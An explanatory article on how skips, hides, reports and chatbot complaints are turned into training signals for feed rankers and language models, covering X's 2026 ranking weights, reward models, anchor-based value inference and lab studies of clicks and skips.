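# Negative user feedback as alignment training data: what skips, hides and complaints reveal

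## What negative feedback is and how it becomes training data

Negative feedback is any user action that a company treats as evidence that an item or an answer was unwanted. For example, a user might flick past a video after two seconds, hide a post on a social network, or type "no, that's wrong" under a chatbot's reply. Companies have long used skips and hides to train recommender systems, the programs that choose and order what a feed shows. They now also use complaints like the one to the chatbot to train language models, the systems behind chatbots.

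The companies want to know the value of each item to her, meaning whether she wanted it by her own judgment. They can observe only her acts, and some acts are much better evidence of value than others.

### Passive signals, active signals and dissatisfied messages

All three acts are negative signals. The skipped video is a passive signal because the user did not intend it as feedback. She may have disliked the clip, seen it the day before, or reached her bus stop. Quickly leaving an article and rejecting a code edit are also passive signals, and companies have trained coding assistants on such rejections. Passive signals take no extra effort from the user, so they accumulate in large numbers.

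Hiding the post is an active signal, meaning that she sent it on purpose through a control. Other such controls are "not interested", thumbs-down, mute, block and report. It is often unclear what the user objects to. Someone who hides a post may dislike the post, its author or its topic, or may be tired of seeing the same thing repeatedly. Someone who reports a post is also accusing it of breaking a rule, and platforms treat reports that way too. LinkedIn disclosed in 2023 that it uses user reports to order the queue for its human reviewers, according to the review *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024). The review also cites a Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were about 0.5% as common as positive ones.

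A dissatisfied message is a chat turn in which the user corrects, rephrases, complains or swears because the last answer failed, such as "No, that's wrong." It doesn't fit neatly with either of the other two kinds of feedback. The user writes it to get a better answer and probably isn't thinking about training, yet it can carry more information than any button press because it may include what was wrong and what the user wanted instead. It is also harder to collect. The log already labels a button press, but a person or program has to find a complaint in the transcript and decide that it is one. The user may also be wrong about the facts.

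Negative feedback is usually compared with preference labels and item-level surveys. A preference label is a judgment, given on request, of which of two outputs is better, often made by a paid annotator. In an item-level survey, a company asks a sample of users about a specific item they have just seen, such as whether a post was worth their time. With both methods, the company chooses whom to ask and what to ask about, and it hears from satisfied people as well as annoyed ones, but it collects less data. With preference labels, the person who judges an answer is also often not the person who needed it, whereas hides and complaints come from the users themselves.

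Much of the literature sorts these acts into "implicit" and "explicit" feedback instead, but two research communities define those terms differently. Writers on feeds generally call watching implicit and pressing a button explicit. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) calls viewing time on TikTok implicit and likes and follows explicit. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, likewise treats pausing over a post while scrolling as implicit. By that usage, a hide is explicit. Papers on language models often reserve "explicit" for a label that somebody requested and call everything else implicit, even a furious correction. The same thumbs-down can therefore be classed as either. "Passive" and "active" avoid the problem because they depend only on whether the user meant the act as feedback.

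### From a hidden post to a ranking score

Each time a feed shows a post, the service can log what the viewer did next: liked it or not, replied or not, hid it or not. A model trains on a great many such records until it can estimate, for a viewer and a post it has not yet seen together, the probability of each act. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study that rebuilds a small version of Twitter's ranker for simulation, writes the prediction for act k as

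p_k = sigmoid(f_k(x))

Here x is a list of facts about the account, the post and the time of day, and f_k(x) is a number that the neural network computes from them. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range between 0 and 1, so that the result can serve as a probability. The feed then orders posts by a ranking score, the weighted sum of these predictions:

ranking score = w_1 × p_1 + w_2 × p_2 + … + w_n × p_n

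The probabilities come from data, but people at the company set the weights, w, in a configuration file and change them often. Logs can show how often a certain kind of viewer hides a certain kind of post, but they don't show that a hide should count against the post. Engineers make that assumption when they give hides a negative weight. An older version of Twitter's code enforced the same assumption for reports. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that this code had 30 weight parameters, most of which could be positive or negative, while the one for reports could range only from −20,000 to 0.

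A press of "not interested" can also serve both as a training example of an outcome the model learns to predict and as an input to later predictions for the same user. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* lists the inputs behind Instagram's estimate of how likely a user is to click "Not Interested", including the number of posts the user has recently marked that way and the number of authors.

### The weights X published in 2026

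Outsiders know more about the weights used by X, formerly Twitter, than about those of any other platform. In 2023 X published a list that gave negative feedback a weight of −74 and a report −369, compared with 0.5 for a like. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay pointed out at the time that these figures were separate from the code. In the older repository that *A Code-Level Audit of X* examined, every weight defaults to zero. On 13 August 2026 the company released a much fuller version of its code, including a configuration file of working weights.

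Antipov (2026) lists them for the Russian security press in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded. The table shows the negative ones and, for each act, the smallest probability that cancels a 5% chance of a like.

| Predicted act | Weight, August 2026 | Probability that cancels a 5% chance of a like |
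|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | – |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.058%, or 1 in 1,728 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.043%, or 1 in 2,352 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.080%, or 1 in 1,248 |
| Report | −234 | 0.011%, or 1 in 9,360 |

Suppose the model gives our viewer a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of pressing "not interested". The predicted like adds 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the predicted dismissal subtracts 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.043. If those were the only two predictions, the post would score about −0.018, even though she is 50 times more likely to like it than to dismiss it. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, X compresses negative totals like this one into a narrow range just above zero, which preserves their relative order but ranks them below every post with a non-negative total.

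X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the probability that a particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Antipov recounts that X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to explain this, because soon after the release people began dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. The note adds that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A weight 468 times larger, applied to a probability over 1,000 times smaller, gives a term less than half the size of the like term. If the report weight were close to the like weight, the prediction about reports would have almost no influence on the order of the feed.

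Past reports still have an effect through training. A model that learns from one person's reports will also change its predictions for similar users. The code comments that Antipov cites describe this effect, saying that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to users with similar behaviour. Social Media Today's claim that the penalties apply only to the viewer is therefore a little too strong. According to the same comments, the ranker takes a negative act into account only if the post reached the user in the home feed, so a report from someone who followed a direct link does not have the same effect.

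The order of the weights suggests that they are not a scale of displeasure. Most people would consider blocking someone harsher than muting them, but X gives blocking roughly half the weight of muting, and less than "not interested". Rarity explains why the negative weights are large as a group. It would explain their order only if X's users mute less often than they block or press "not interested", and the published explanation doesn't include that claim. Each weight both corrects for frequency and reflects how much the company cares about that kind of feedback, so an outsider cannot separate the two from the weight alone.

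X's ranking score also includes a passive signal, the time a viewer is predicted to spend on a post. In 2023 Narayanan was glad to find no sign of dwell time in Twitter's formula, because he thought people stare at trashy content they would never choose to share. The 2026 weights do include it, at 0.004 per predicted second by JOPR's reading. A post that the model expects to hold a viewer for thirty seconds gains 0.12, as much as it would from a 24% chance of a like, while a post she is likely to skip after one second gains 0.004. This term subtracts nothing for a skip, but the post falls behind others that the model expects her to view for longer.

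Peter Mick reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, he reports that the weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by about the start of December, in four steps, while the weights of mute, block and report did not change. He presents this as a tougher penalty. The penalty did grow relative to copying a post's link, from 2.2 to 2.8 times that action's weight, which stayed at 20. But it shrank relative to a like, whose weight rose from 0.5 to 0.708. One "not interested" offset 86 equally probable likes in August and offsets 79 now.

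Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that no outsider can confirm that the live service runs the published code. The objection is strongest for the weights, which a company can change without changing anything else. The three readings agree on what X published, but this doesn't confirm what X runs.

### From a complaint to a reward

A chatbot has no stock of posts to sort. It composes its answer, so feedback can improve it only by changing the model that does the composing. The standard procedure starts from preference labels. Annotators see two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that predicts human approval, to assign each answer a number r such that

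P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If both answers have the same reward, the predicted chance that an annotator picks A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer wouldn't change them, and a reward of 3 means nothing without another answer's reward to compare it with.

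In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm changes the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score when the chatbot drifts far from its starting point, because a reward model is least reliable on text unlike the text it learned from. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

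Negative signals are hard to use in this kind of training because a thumbs-down rates one answer and provides no second answer for comparison. Developers can make a pair by treating the answer that provoked "no, that's wrong" as B, the rejected answer, and the corrected answer that followed as A, the preferred one, although the chatbot had seen the complaint only when it wrote A. They can also train a model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down for single answers and use its output as a reward, either alone or in a weighted sum with other rewards, which makes the chatbot's training objective much like a feed's ranking score.

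A hard question or an irritable user lowers the scores of both answers to a prompt about equally, so the effect cancels out in r_A − r_B. With no second answer to compare, a lone thumbs-down mixes that effect with the quality of the answer. Training a chatbot on a thumbs-down also affects more people than hiding a post does. When our viewer hides a post, the forecasts change mostly for her and people who behave like her, but when developers train a shared chatbot on her thumbs-down, they change the model that answers everyone.

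## What theory says a hide or a skip can reveal

A developer can assume what one button means and use the log to infer what every other action means, instead of choosing a weight for each action as X's engineers do.

### One button as the anchor

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed this approach on Twitter's data. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user wanted the item and 0 if not. They then pick an anchor variable, one observed act whose link to V they take as known. Their anchor was "See less often" (SLO), a button that users could press on notifications recommending a tweet. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they want:

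P(V=1 | SLO=1) = 0

The aim is to find P(V=1 | behaviours), the probability that the user wanted the item given everything the user did with it. A platform could then rank items by this probability instead of by a sum with hand-picked weights.

The simplest case has only two acts, clicking and pressing SLO. By assumption, every press comes from someone who did not want the item. The share of clickers who press SLO therefore equals the share of clickers who did not want the item, multiplied by the rate at which such people press:

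P(SLO | click) = P(V=0 | click) × P(SLO | V=0)

This holds only if clicking does not itself change anyone's chance of pressing SLO. Rearranging gives

P(V=1 | click) = 1 − P(SLO | click) / P(SLO | V=0)

The log supplies the top of the fraction, but to calculate the bottom the developer has to guess the share of all items that users want, called the prior. Milli and colleagues set it at 0.5. Suppose users press SLO on 1% of items, all of them unwanted. Then P(SLO | V=0) is 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. If users press SLO on 0.8% of the items they click, a click implies a value of 1 − 0.008 / 0.02 = 0.6. This is slightly above the prior, so the developer can treat a click as mild evidence of value without having to ask users.

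The 0.6 depends on the guess about what share of items users want. If they want only 20%, the denominator falls to 0.0125 and the same click implies 0.36. A wrong guess doesn't change the order of the scores, because an act that goes with fewer presses of SLO always scores higher than one that goes with more.

The same formula appears in medicine, where records list diagnosed diseases but a missing diagnosis does not mean that the patient is healthy. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys methods for data like this, in which only some positive cases are labeled and the unlabeled cases may be positive or negative. The standard correction estimates the probability that a patient with certain symptoms is ill by dividing the probability that such a patient has a diagnosis by the share of all ill people who have one. It works only if doctors are equally likely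 to diagnose every ill person, whatever the symptoms. For hides, the equivalent condition is that users are equally likely to hide every item they don't want.

### When people click in order to judge

That condition fails if people click on things to find out whether they want them. Suppose people who have read an unwanted tweet press SLO 4% of the time instead of 2%, because they now know what they are objecting to. Clickers would then press SLO 1.6% of the time instead of 0.8%, and the correct calculation would be 1 − 0.016 / 0.04 = 0.6, the same as before. But the formula still uses 2%, so it gives 1 − 0.016 / 0.02 = 0.2, which makes a click look like strong evidence that the user did not want the item.

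To handle such cases, Milli and colleagues drew a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one act to another means that the first can change the probability of the second. Take any combination b of acts other than SLO, such as clicking, watching the video and not replying. The log shows how often this combination occurs with a press of SLO and how often without one. Each of these frequencies is the sum of a wanted part and an unwanted part:

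P(SLO=1, b) = P(SLO=1 | b, V=1) × P(b, V=1) + P(SLO=1 | b, V=0) × P(b, V=0)

P(SLO=0, b) = P(SLO=0 | b, V=1) × P(b, V=1) + P(SLO=0 | b, V=0) × P(b, V=0)

The two unknowns are P(b, V=1) and P(b, V=0), and their ratio gives the value that b implies. A developer who knows how often people press SLO on wanted and on unwanted items can solve for both. The paper makes three assumptions to derive this result.

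The anchor must be sensitive to value, meaning that people press SLO at different rates on wanted and unwanted items whatever else they have done. Otherwise the two equations contain the same information and have no unique solution. The anchor must also have no children in the network, so that pressing SLO does not change the chance of any other act. The press rate then depends only on value and on the few acts with arrows into SLO, so the developer doesn't need a separate rate for every combination of acts. Finally, a press must be equally informative about value whatever preceded it. This last assumption follows from Milli and colleagues' decision to set P(V=1 | SLO=1) to zero, since a probability that is zero overall cannot be above zero for any group of pressers.

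They fitted the model to three days of notifications, covering millions of users. Their first network had no arrows from clicking or opening to SLO, because Twitter let people press SLO without doing either. They added the arrows when they found that people were more likely to press SLO after clicking or opening. The table shows the probability of value that each act implies in the two versions, compared with a prior of 0.5.

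| Act | Without the link to SLO | With the link to SLO |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off notifications | 0 | 0 |
| Click in the notifications tab | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from the phone's home screen | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Stay more than 6 seconds | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Stay more than 20 seconds | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Reply | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Like | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Quote the tweet | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Without the link, clicking on a notification and reading the tweet for 20 seconds each count as evidence against wanting the notification. In the simple formula, the 0.316 corresponds to clickers pressing SLO about 1.4 times as often as everyone else. An even cruder version that treated all the acts as unrelated once value was fixed gave impossible probabilities, such as −1.194 for a click.

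The improved score for clicks came from assumptions about which notifications users wanted, not from the SLO button. Once clicking has an arrow into SLO, the method also needs the rates at which people click on wanted and on unwanted notifications, which aren't in the log. Milli and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that its algorithm had chosen, assuming that users wanted none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. If people clicked on 7% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, for example, these assumptions would put the value of a click at 0.65, close to the published figure. That calculation doesn't use SLO presses, although they still matter for later acts such as replies and likes.

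The comparison also has a weakness, which the authors acknowledge. If Twitter had trained its algorithm to attract clicks, people would click more on what it selected for reasons other than value. Clicks would then look valuable partly because the algorithm was trained to attract them.

They judged the results by whether the numbers looked sensible. Likes should outrank clicks, and every act except turning off notifications should score above 0.5. The final network passes, but they had revised it after an earlier one failed. They describe other evidence that would help, including user research and a comparison with survey answers, but did not collect it for this paper. The perfect score for quoting a tweet is a reason to want that evidence, since people often quote a tweet to mock it. The simple formula gives 1.0 whenever nobody who quoted a tweet also pressed SLO, and someone who enjoyed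 mocking a tweet may have no reason to press it.

The table has no row for a skip, but the simplest equivalent is failing to stay for six seconds. The scores for staying and leaving, weighted by how many people do each, must average to the prior of 0.5. If half of all recipients stay, and staying implies a score of 0.802, then leaving implies about 0.2. If only 5% stay, leaving implies 0.48, which is hardly evidence. A skip is therefore more informative where most people stay.

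### Whether people hide only what they don't want

Facebook found some users for whom the anchor assumption is false. In *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*, Tas and Wang (2015) reported for the company that most users hide posts only occasionally and that a hide is usually a strong sign that the person did not want the post. But a small group hid almost everything, including posts they had just liked or commented on. Business Insider's *Facebook had to change its newsfeed* quotes Slate's explanation that these people used the button to mark posts as read, the way people archive email. According to the same account, 5% of users did 85% of the hiding, and those who hid almost everything were a small subset of that 5%.

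Such a person hides wanted and unwanted posts at nearly the same rate, so the hides reveal almost nothing about value. Facebook responded by giving hides less weight for this group alone. A developer who instead pooled everyone's hides and applied the anchor method would undervalue likes. Suppose users hide 1% of posts overall but 1.2% of the posts they have liked, because the people clearing their feeds also like a lot of posts. With a prior of 0.5, the simple formula would put the value of a liked post at 1 − 0.012 / 0.02 = 0.4, which is below the prior, so a like would count against the post.

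Mistaken hides do less damage if they are unrelated to the user's other acts. Suppose a fifth of all hides fall on wanted posts by accident. In the original example, a click would then imply a value of 0.67 instead of 0.6. A developer who assumes that every hide is sincere gets scores that are too close to 0.5 but in the right order. Whether the errors are related to the behaviour the developer is trying to interpret therefore matters more than how many errors there are.

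Even a sincere hide can mislead a ranker. If a user hides a recipe because she cooked it last week, the anchor assumption holds for that showing, but a ranker that concludes she dislikes recipes has gone wrong at the next step. She may also read a former friend's post with interest and hide it to punish the friend, in which case the assumption itself fails. (Organised misuse of such buttons is a separate problem.)

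One remedy is to ask users why they hid something. Eulenstein (2014), in *Listening to People's Feedback to Show Better Ads*, announced that Facebook had begun doing this for ads. If someone hid an ad as irrelevant, the company concluded that it had shown the ad to the wrong person, but if they hid it as offensive, it concluded that the ad was probably bad for other people too. In the anchor model, the reason shows whether the hide is evidence about V for one user or for many.

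Milli and colleagues had similar doubts about positive anchors. They advised against treating a like on Twitter as proof of value, because people liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. A click on "See less often" is less ambiguous, at least in that people are unlikely to use it as a bookmark.

### Why silence is not approval

Most users who dislike a post do nothing. In a simple model, each user hides a post only if their annoyance reaches a personal threshold. On a scale of 10, a patient user's threshold might be 9 and an irritable user's 3. A hide from the patient user is then evidence of a much worse post than a hide from the irritable one. If the irritable user doesn't hide a post, it probably caused them little annoyance, but the patient user could have felt almost any amount without hiding it.

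Averaged over all users, the absence of a hide is very weak evidence that a user wanted a post. In the worked example, users hide 2% of the posts they don't want and none of the posts they do. If half of all posts are unwanted, a post that a user scrolls past without hiding still has a 49.5% chance (0.49 / 0.99) of being unwanted. A system that treats every unhidden post as a success is therefore wrong about nearly half of them.

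The threshold also makes it hard to compare users. Suppose one person dislikes 10% of her feed and hides a tenth of what she dislikes, while another dislikes 2% and hides half of that. Both hide 1% of posts, so their hide rates don't show that the first dislikes five times as much of her feed. Eulenstein reported that Facebook would treat feedback from people who seldom hide ads as a stronger signal. This makes sense if they are patient, since their rare hides then indicate serious annoyance, but less sense if they simply see few bad ads. Facebook found in testing that these people hid 30% fewer ads after the change, so the extra weight helped it avoid ads they would have hidden, but the result does not show how many unwanted ads they still tolerated.

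*The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* (Dellarocas and Wood, 2006) proved that, without further assumptions, nobody can use reports alone to separate how often people have a bad experience from how often they report one. It also showed that plausible assumptions are enough on eBay, where at the time buyer and seller could each rate a sale as positive, neutral or negative, or say nothing. That makes 16 possible combinations per sale, and the paper's basic model has 15 unknowns. If traders either report honestly or stay silent, the frequencies of the 16 combinations determine the unknowns.

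They applied this to 51,062 auctions of rare coins in 2002. About 99% of buyers' ratings were positive. Using the basic model, they estimated that satisfied buyers left a rating 82% of the time, very dissatisfied buyers 41% of the time and mildly dissatisfied buyers only 1.7% of the time. The 41% estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 77%. Using their most detailed model, they estimated that 79% of buyers were satisfied and that most of the others were mildly dissatisfied and left no rating.

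These rates would not carry over to a feed, because eBay's traders had reason to fear a bad rating in return for giving one and to hope for praise in return for praise, whereas someone who hides a post gets nothing back from its author. The threshold model still predicts the jump from 1.7% to 41%, and a feed's users also have little reason to report mild displeasure. But a feed has no second rater, so the same calculation can't be done there.

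Hide rates are better for ranking posts than for counting the unwanted ones. Bekker and Davis show that if people are most likely to label the cases that most clearly deserve it, sorting by the observed rate still gives the right order, even though the rate understates the problem. So if users hide most readily what is most clearly unwanted, a post with more hides per viewing is more likely to be unwanted. The order fails when something else drives the hiding. If one audience hides one in 20 of the posts it dislikes and another hides one in 200, two equally unwelcome posts will differ tenfold in hides per viewing. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that classifiers improve when developers allow for this kind of selection bias, even without knowing exactly how people choose what to label.

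### A complaint as a choice

A person who complains has chosen to complain, and the alternatives she passed up are part of the evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn this idea into a recipe for interpreting almost any human act. They wrote it for robots that learn what people want. The designer lists the options a person was choosing from, says what outcome each option leads to, and assumes that people tend to choose better outcomes:

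P(person chooses c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum over all options c′ of exp(β × r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of the outcome that option c leads to, and β measures how reliably people pick the best option. If β is 0, they choose at random. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula that developers use for preference labels.

A person who switches off a robot could have left it alone, so the robot can learn that the person would rather it stood still than carried on with its plan. Similarly, a viewer who skips a video chooses between the rest of that video and whatever comes next, and the skip shows that she expected more from the next one. Whether she skips therefore depends partly on what else the feed offers. She may skip a decent video on an excellent feed but watch all of the same video on a poor one.

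The standard behind a thumbs-down can also change over time. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how its performance compared with their expectations. They therefore interpret a punishment as a preference for what the person expected over what the robot did. If chatbot users judge answers the same way, they will expect more as the chatbot improves, and the share of answers that get a thumbs-down could stay level while the answers get better.

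The formula also shows how complaints differ from preference labels. Let r be what a user gains by leaving a post on her screen, compared with removing it, and let k be the effort of hiding it. With β equal to 1,

P(hide) = sigmoid(−r − k)

If she hides posts of some type 1% of the time, r + k must be 4.6. She might like them (r = 4.6) and find the button effortless to use (k = 0), or dislike them (r = −1) and find the button a nuisance (k = 5.6). Hides alone cannot distinguish these cases, because every observation depends on both the post's value to her and the effort k, which acts as the complaint threshold.

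The term k cancels out, though, when the same user sees two types of post and both take equal effort to hide. If she hides one type 1% of the time and the other 2% of the time, the rewards of the two types differ by 0.7. By the Bradley–Terry formula, she would choose a post of the first type over one of the second about 67% of the time. Enough hides can give the same information as preference labels, as long as k stays constant. Twitter's clickers show how easily k can change.

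A preference label avoids the problem because the annotator has to answer, but it does not show whether either option was good, since the annotator must pick one even when both are useless. If the anchor assumption is right, a hide can show that a particular post was unwanted in absolute terms. However, hides cover only the few posts that annoyed somebody enough to hide them, while preference labels also cover the large middle range of answers that nobody would bother to complain about.

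The recipe's weak point is its assumption about which options the user had. If a user has never noticed the "not interested" button, she didn't choose scrolling over pressing it, so her scrolling is no evidence that she tolerated the post. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. The harm varies widely with the type of error, and under some conditions the mistake does no harm on average.

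A complaint can be more informative when users have more buttons to choose from. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who turns a robot off has also declined to correct it, which suggests that a correction would not have been enough. Similarly, a user who blocks an author when she could have hidden the post is probably objecting to more than the post. That inference again requires her to have known about both controls.

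### When people watch what they would rather skip

The choice formula allows for mistakes, but treats them as random. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan study mistakes that mostly go in one direction. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

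In their model, two decision-makers share control of the user. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. Only when the item doesn't appeal to system 1 can system 2, which thinks ahead, decide whether to leave. The model judges the user's welfare by system 2's preferences. Each item gives system 2 an average benefit v until it has had enough, and nothing after that. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could be doing instead. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, and system 1 forces the user to continue with probability p. For a user who visits at all, the averages are

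session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p × W / (1 − p)

Two feeds might both have v = 2 and W = 1. On the first, system 1 never takes over and system 2 wants nine items on average, so the session lasts nine items and the user's welfare is 9. On the second, system 2 wants only five items, but p is 0.8, so system 1 keeps the user there for another four. This session also lasts nine items, but the welfare is 5 − 4 = 1. A platform that records only session lengths sees no difference between the feeds.

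On reflection, the user did not want the four extra items, but she stayed for them anyway. If skipping takes the same self-control as leaving, she won't have skipped them either. The absence of a skip is then weakest as evidence of value on the feeds that are hardest to stop using, and the 0.991 that Milli and colleagues assign to staying for more than 20 seconds would be too high there. An active signal might be more reliable, since pressing a hide button takes more deliberation than letting a video run, but a user acting on system 1 may not press anything.

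A study by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song provides experimental evidence for the conflict. They let people set limits on their own phone use that were hard to override, and concluded that people consume more digital media than they would have chosen for themselves in advance. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on recommender systems, cites the study and argues that behaviour is therefore a poor guide to second-order desires, meaning what people want to want.

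Kleinberg and colleagues openly choose to side with system 2. Someone who gives more weight to enjoyment in the moment would count fewer of the extra items as unwanted. The researchers also don't claim that every appeal to impulse is harmful. In one of their examples, making the content more tempting also makes it more worthwhile, and welfare rises before it falls. The platform still can't tell from behaviour within a session whether more tempting content would raise or lower welfare.

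They suggest looking for evidence that system 1 doesn't control. Besides asking users, a platform can insert a pause, which returns control to system 2, and count how many people leave at once. It can also track who comes back. In the model, system 2 decides whether to visit, so if a feed becomes more tempting without becoming better, sessions grow longer until the user abruptly quits. Longer sessions among the remaining users, combined with fewer visitors, would suggest this is happening, which a count of skips would not show.

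## Laboratory tests of passive signals against stated judgments

In a laboratory, researchers can record a passive signal, ask the person to judge the same item, and count how often the two agree. Milli and colleagues could not make this comparison because Twitter's log did not record what people thought of each notification. They could only check whether their estimates looked sensible.

### Search results that people pass over

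This kind of test goes back to web search, where the obvious passive signal is a result that the searcher doesn't click. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) asked students at Cornell University to answer ten questions using Google while an eye tracker followed their gaze. The tasks included finding a statistician's homepage and naming the discoverer of the first modern antibiotic. The first round had 34 students, 29 of whom gave usable eye data. Five other people then acted as judges, viewing the results from each page in random order and ranking them by how promising the title and text snippet looked.

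The eye-tracking data showed that students often hadn't looked at the results they didn't click on, so a missing click often doesn't mean they rejected the result. Before clicking on the first result, they had looked at the second only 57% of the time and at the sixth only 4%. But they generally read from the top down, so they had usually seen the results above the one they clicked. Before clicking on the third result, they had looked at the second 83% of the time and at the first 74%, but at the fourth only 48%.

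Joachims and colleagues proposed a rule called "Click > Skip Above", which assumes that a searcher prefers each result she clicks to every higher result she did not click. If she clicks only the third result, the rule produces two preferences, for the third over the first and over the second. If she clicks the first, third and fifth, it produces three preferences, for the third over the second and for the fifth over both the second and the fourth. It produces no preferences about the results below her last click.

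In the first round, these preferences matched the judges' rankings 80.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. These figures exclude pairs that a judge considered equally good, so the test doesn't count it as an error when the rule treats a skipped result as worse than an equally good one that the searcher clicked.

A promising snippet can also lead to a useless page. In a second round, with 22 students, the judges ranked the pages themselves as well as the snippets. The rule matched their rankings of the pages 78.2% of the time, while the judges agreed with each other 86.4% of the time.

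The skip-above rule works because it compares results with one another. A click on its own is poor evidence of quality, since the students trusted Google's order, but the rule uses only cases in which a searcher passed over a higher result despite that trust. When a student clicked on only one of the top two results, it was the first in 19 of 20 cases where the judges preferred the first, and in 5 of 7 where they preferred the second. These are small numbers, but the pattern persisted when the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for another group. A third group got the whole page in reverse order and clicked on worse results than the others did, presumably because they had to look further for good ones. The rule's accuracy did not change significantly on the altered pages.

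Joachims and colleagues also tried a rule that prefers a clicked result to the unclicked one directly below it. In the first round it scored 84.1%, higher than skip-above. But Google had usually put the better result on top, so always clicking the first result would have scored 62.4%. On the reversed pages the rule's accuracy fell to 70.0%. The same problem can affect any test of this kind on a service that already ranks its items well, because a signal that merely follows the ranking will often agree with the judges.

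The judges could stand in for the searchers because they knew what question each search was meant to answer. A viewer scrolling through a feed has no assigned question, so an outsider would find it much harder to judge whether she wanted to see a post.

### When leaving means the question was answered

The skip-above rule has nothing to compare when a searcher clicks on no results. Search companies generally treated such visits as failures until Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, pointed out that many might be successes. In a "good abandonment", the results page answers the question, so the user has no reason to click or search again. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and leave.

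Researchers at Google sampled 3,600 abandoned searches from one week in 2008, made on phones and computers in the United States, Japan and China. They counted a search as abandoned if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. They judged, from the query alone, whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The share of searches that such a page could have answered ranged from 19% on computers in Japan to 55% on phones in the United States, and was higher on phones than on computers in all three countries.

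They intended these figures as upper limits. In the pages Google had returned, they found a full or possible answer for an average of 70% of the answerable phone searches and 56% of those on computers. Multiplying the averages suggests that roughly a third of abandoned phone searches, and one in seven on computers, may have succeeded.

Li and colleagues did not ask any of these searchers what they had wanted. One of the three researchers later searched for "iupui" while watching a basketball game, to find out which university the letters stood for. Under the team's criteria, this was a search for a website and leaving without a click was a failure, but the researcher had found the name on the results page.

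*Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers about past abandonments and also asked people for their reasons as they left. Satisfaction was a common reason, but one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. Knowing exactly which questions a search engine had answered would therefore not be enough to explain every departure. Similarly, a chat user who leaves after one answer without complaining may have what she needs or may have given up.

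### Why people skip songs

A skipped song is ambiguous evidence of dislike, though it seems clearer than an unclicked link because the listener has usually heard some of it. She may skip it because she dislikes it, has heard it too often, or doesn't want it at that moment. Most of the research uses listening logs, which record when people skip but not why.

Meggetto, Revie and colleagues (2023), in *Why People Skip Music?*, trained a model on Spotify sessions of 10 to 20 tracks to predict whether the listener would skip each one. The model relied more on the listener's own behaviour, such as the action that had started the track, than on information about the song or the time of day. This suggests that skipping depends heavily on how a person is listening, although the data about each song may have missed what people dislike in it. The researchers suggest that someone may skip a favourite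 song after hearing it recently elsewhere, but they did not ask any listeners about this.

Other logs suggest that attention strongly affects how often people skip. Music Machinery's *the skip* (2014) found that listeners skip nearly every second song. They skip more at weekends and after work, when they have time to pay attention, and less when music plays in the background. *The Music Streaming Sessions Dataset* (2019), a collection of Spotify sessions, similarly suggests that people in a "lean-back" mode, who let the music run, are less likely to skip a song than people who chose it themselves. If skipping mainly measured dislike, we would expect people to skip their own choices least.

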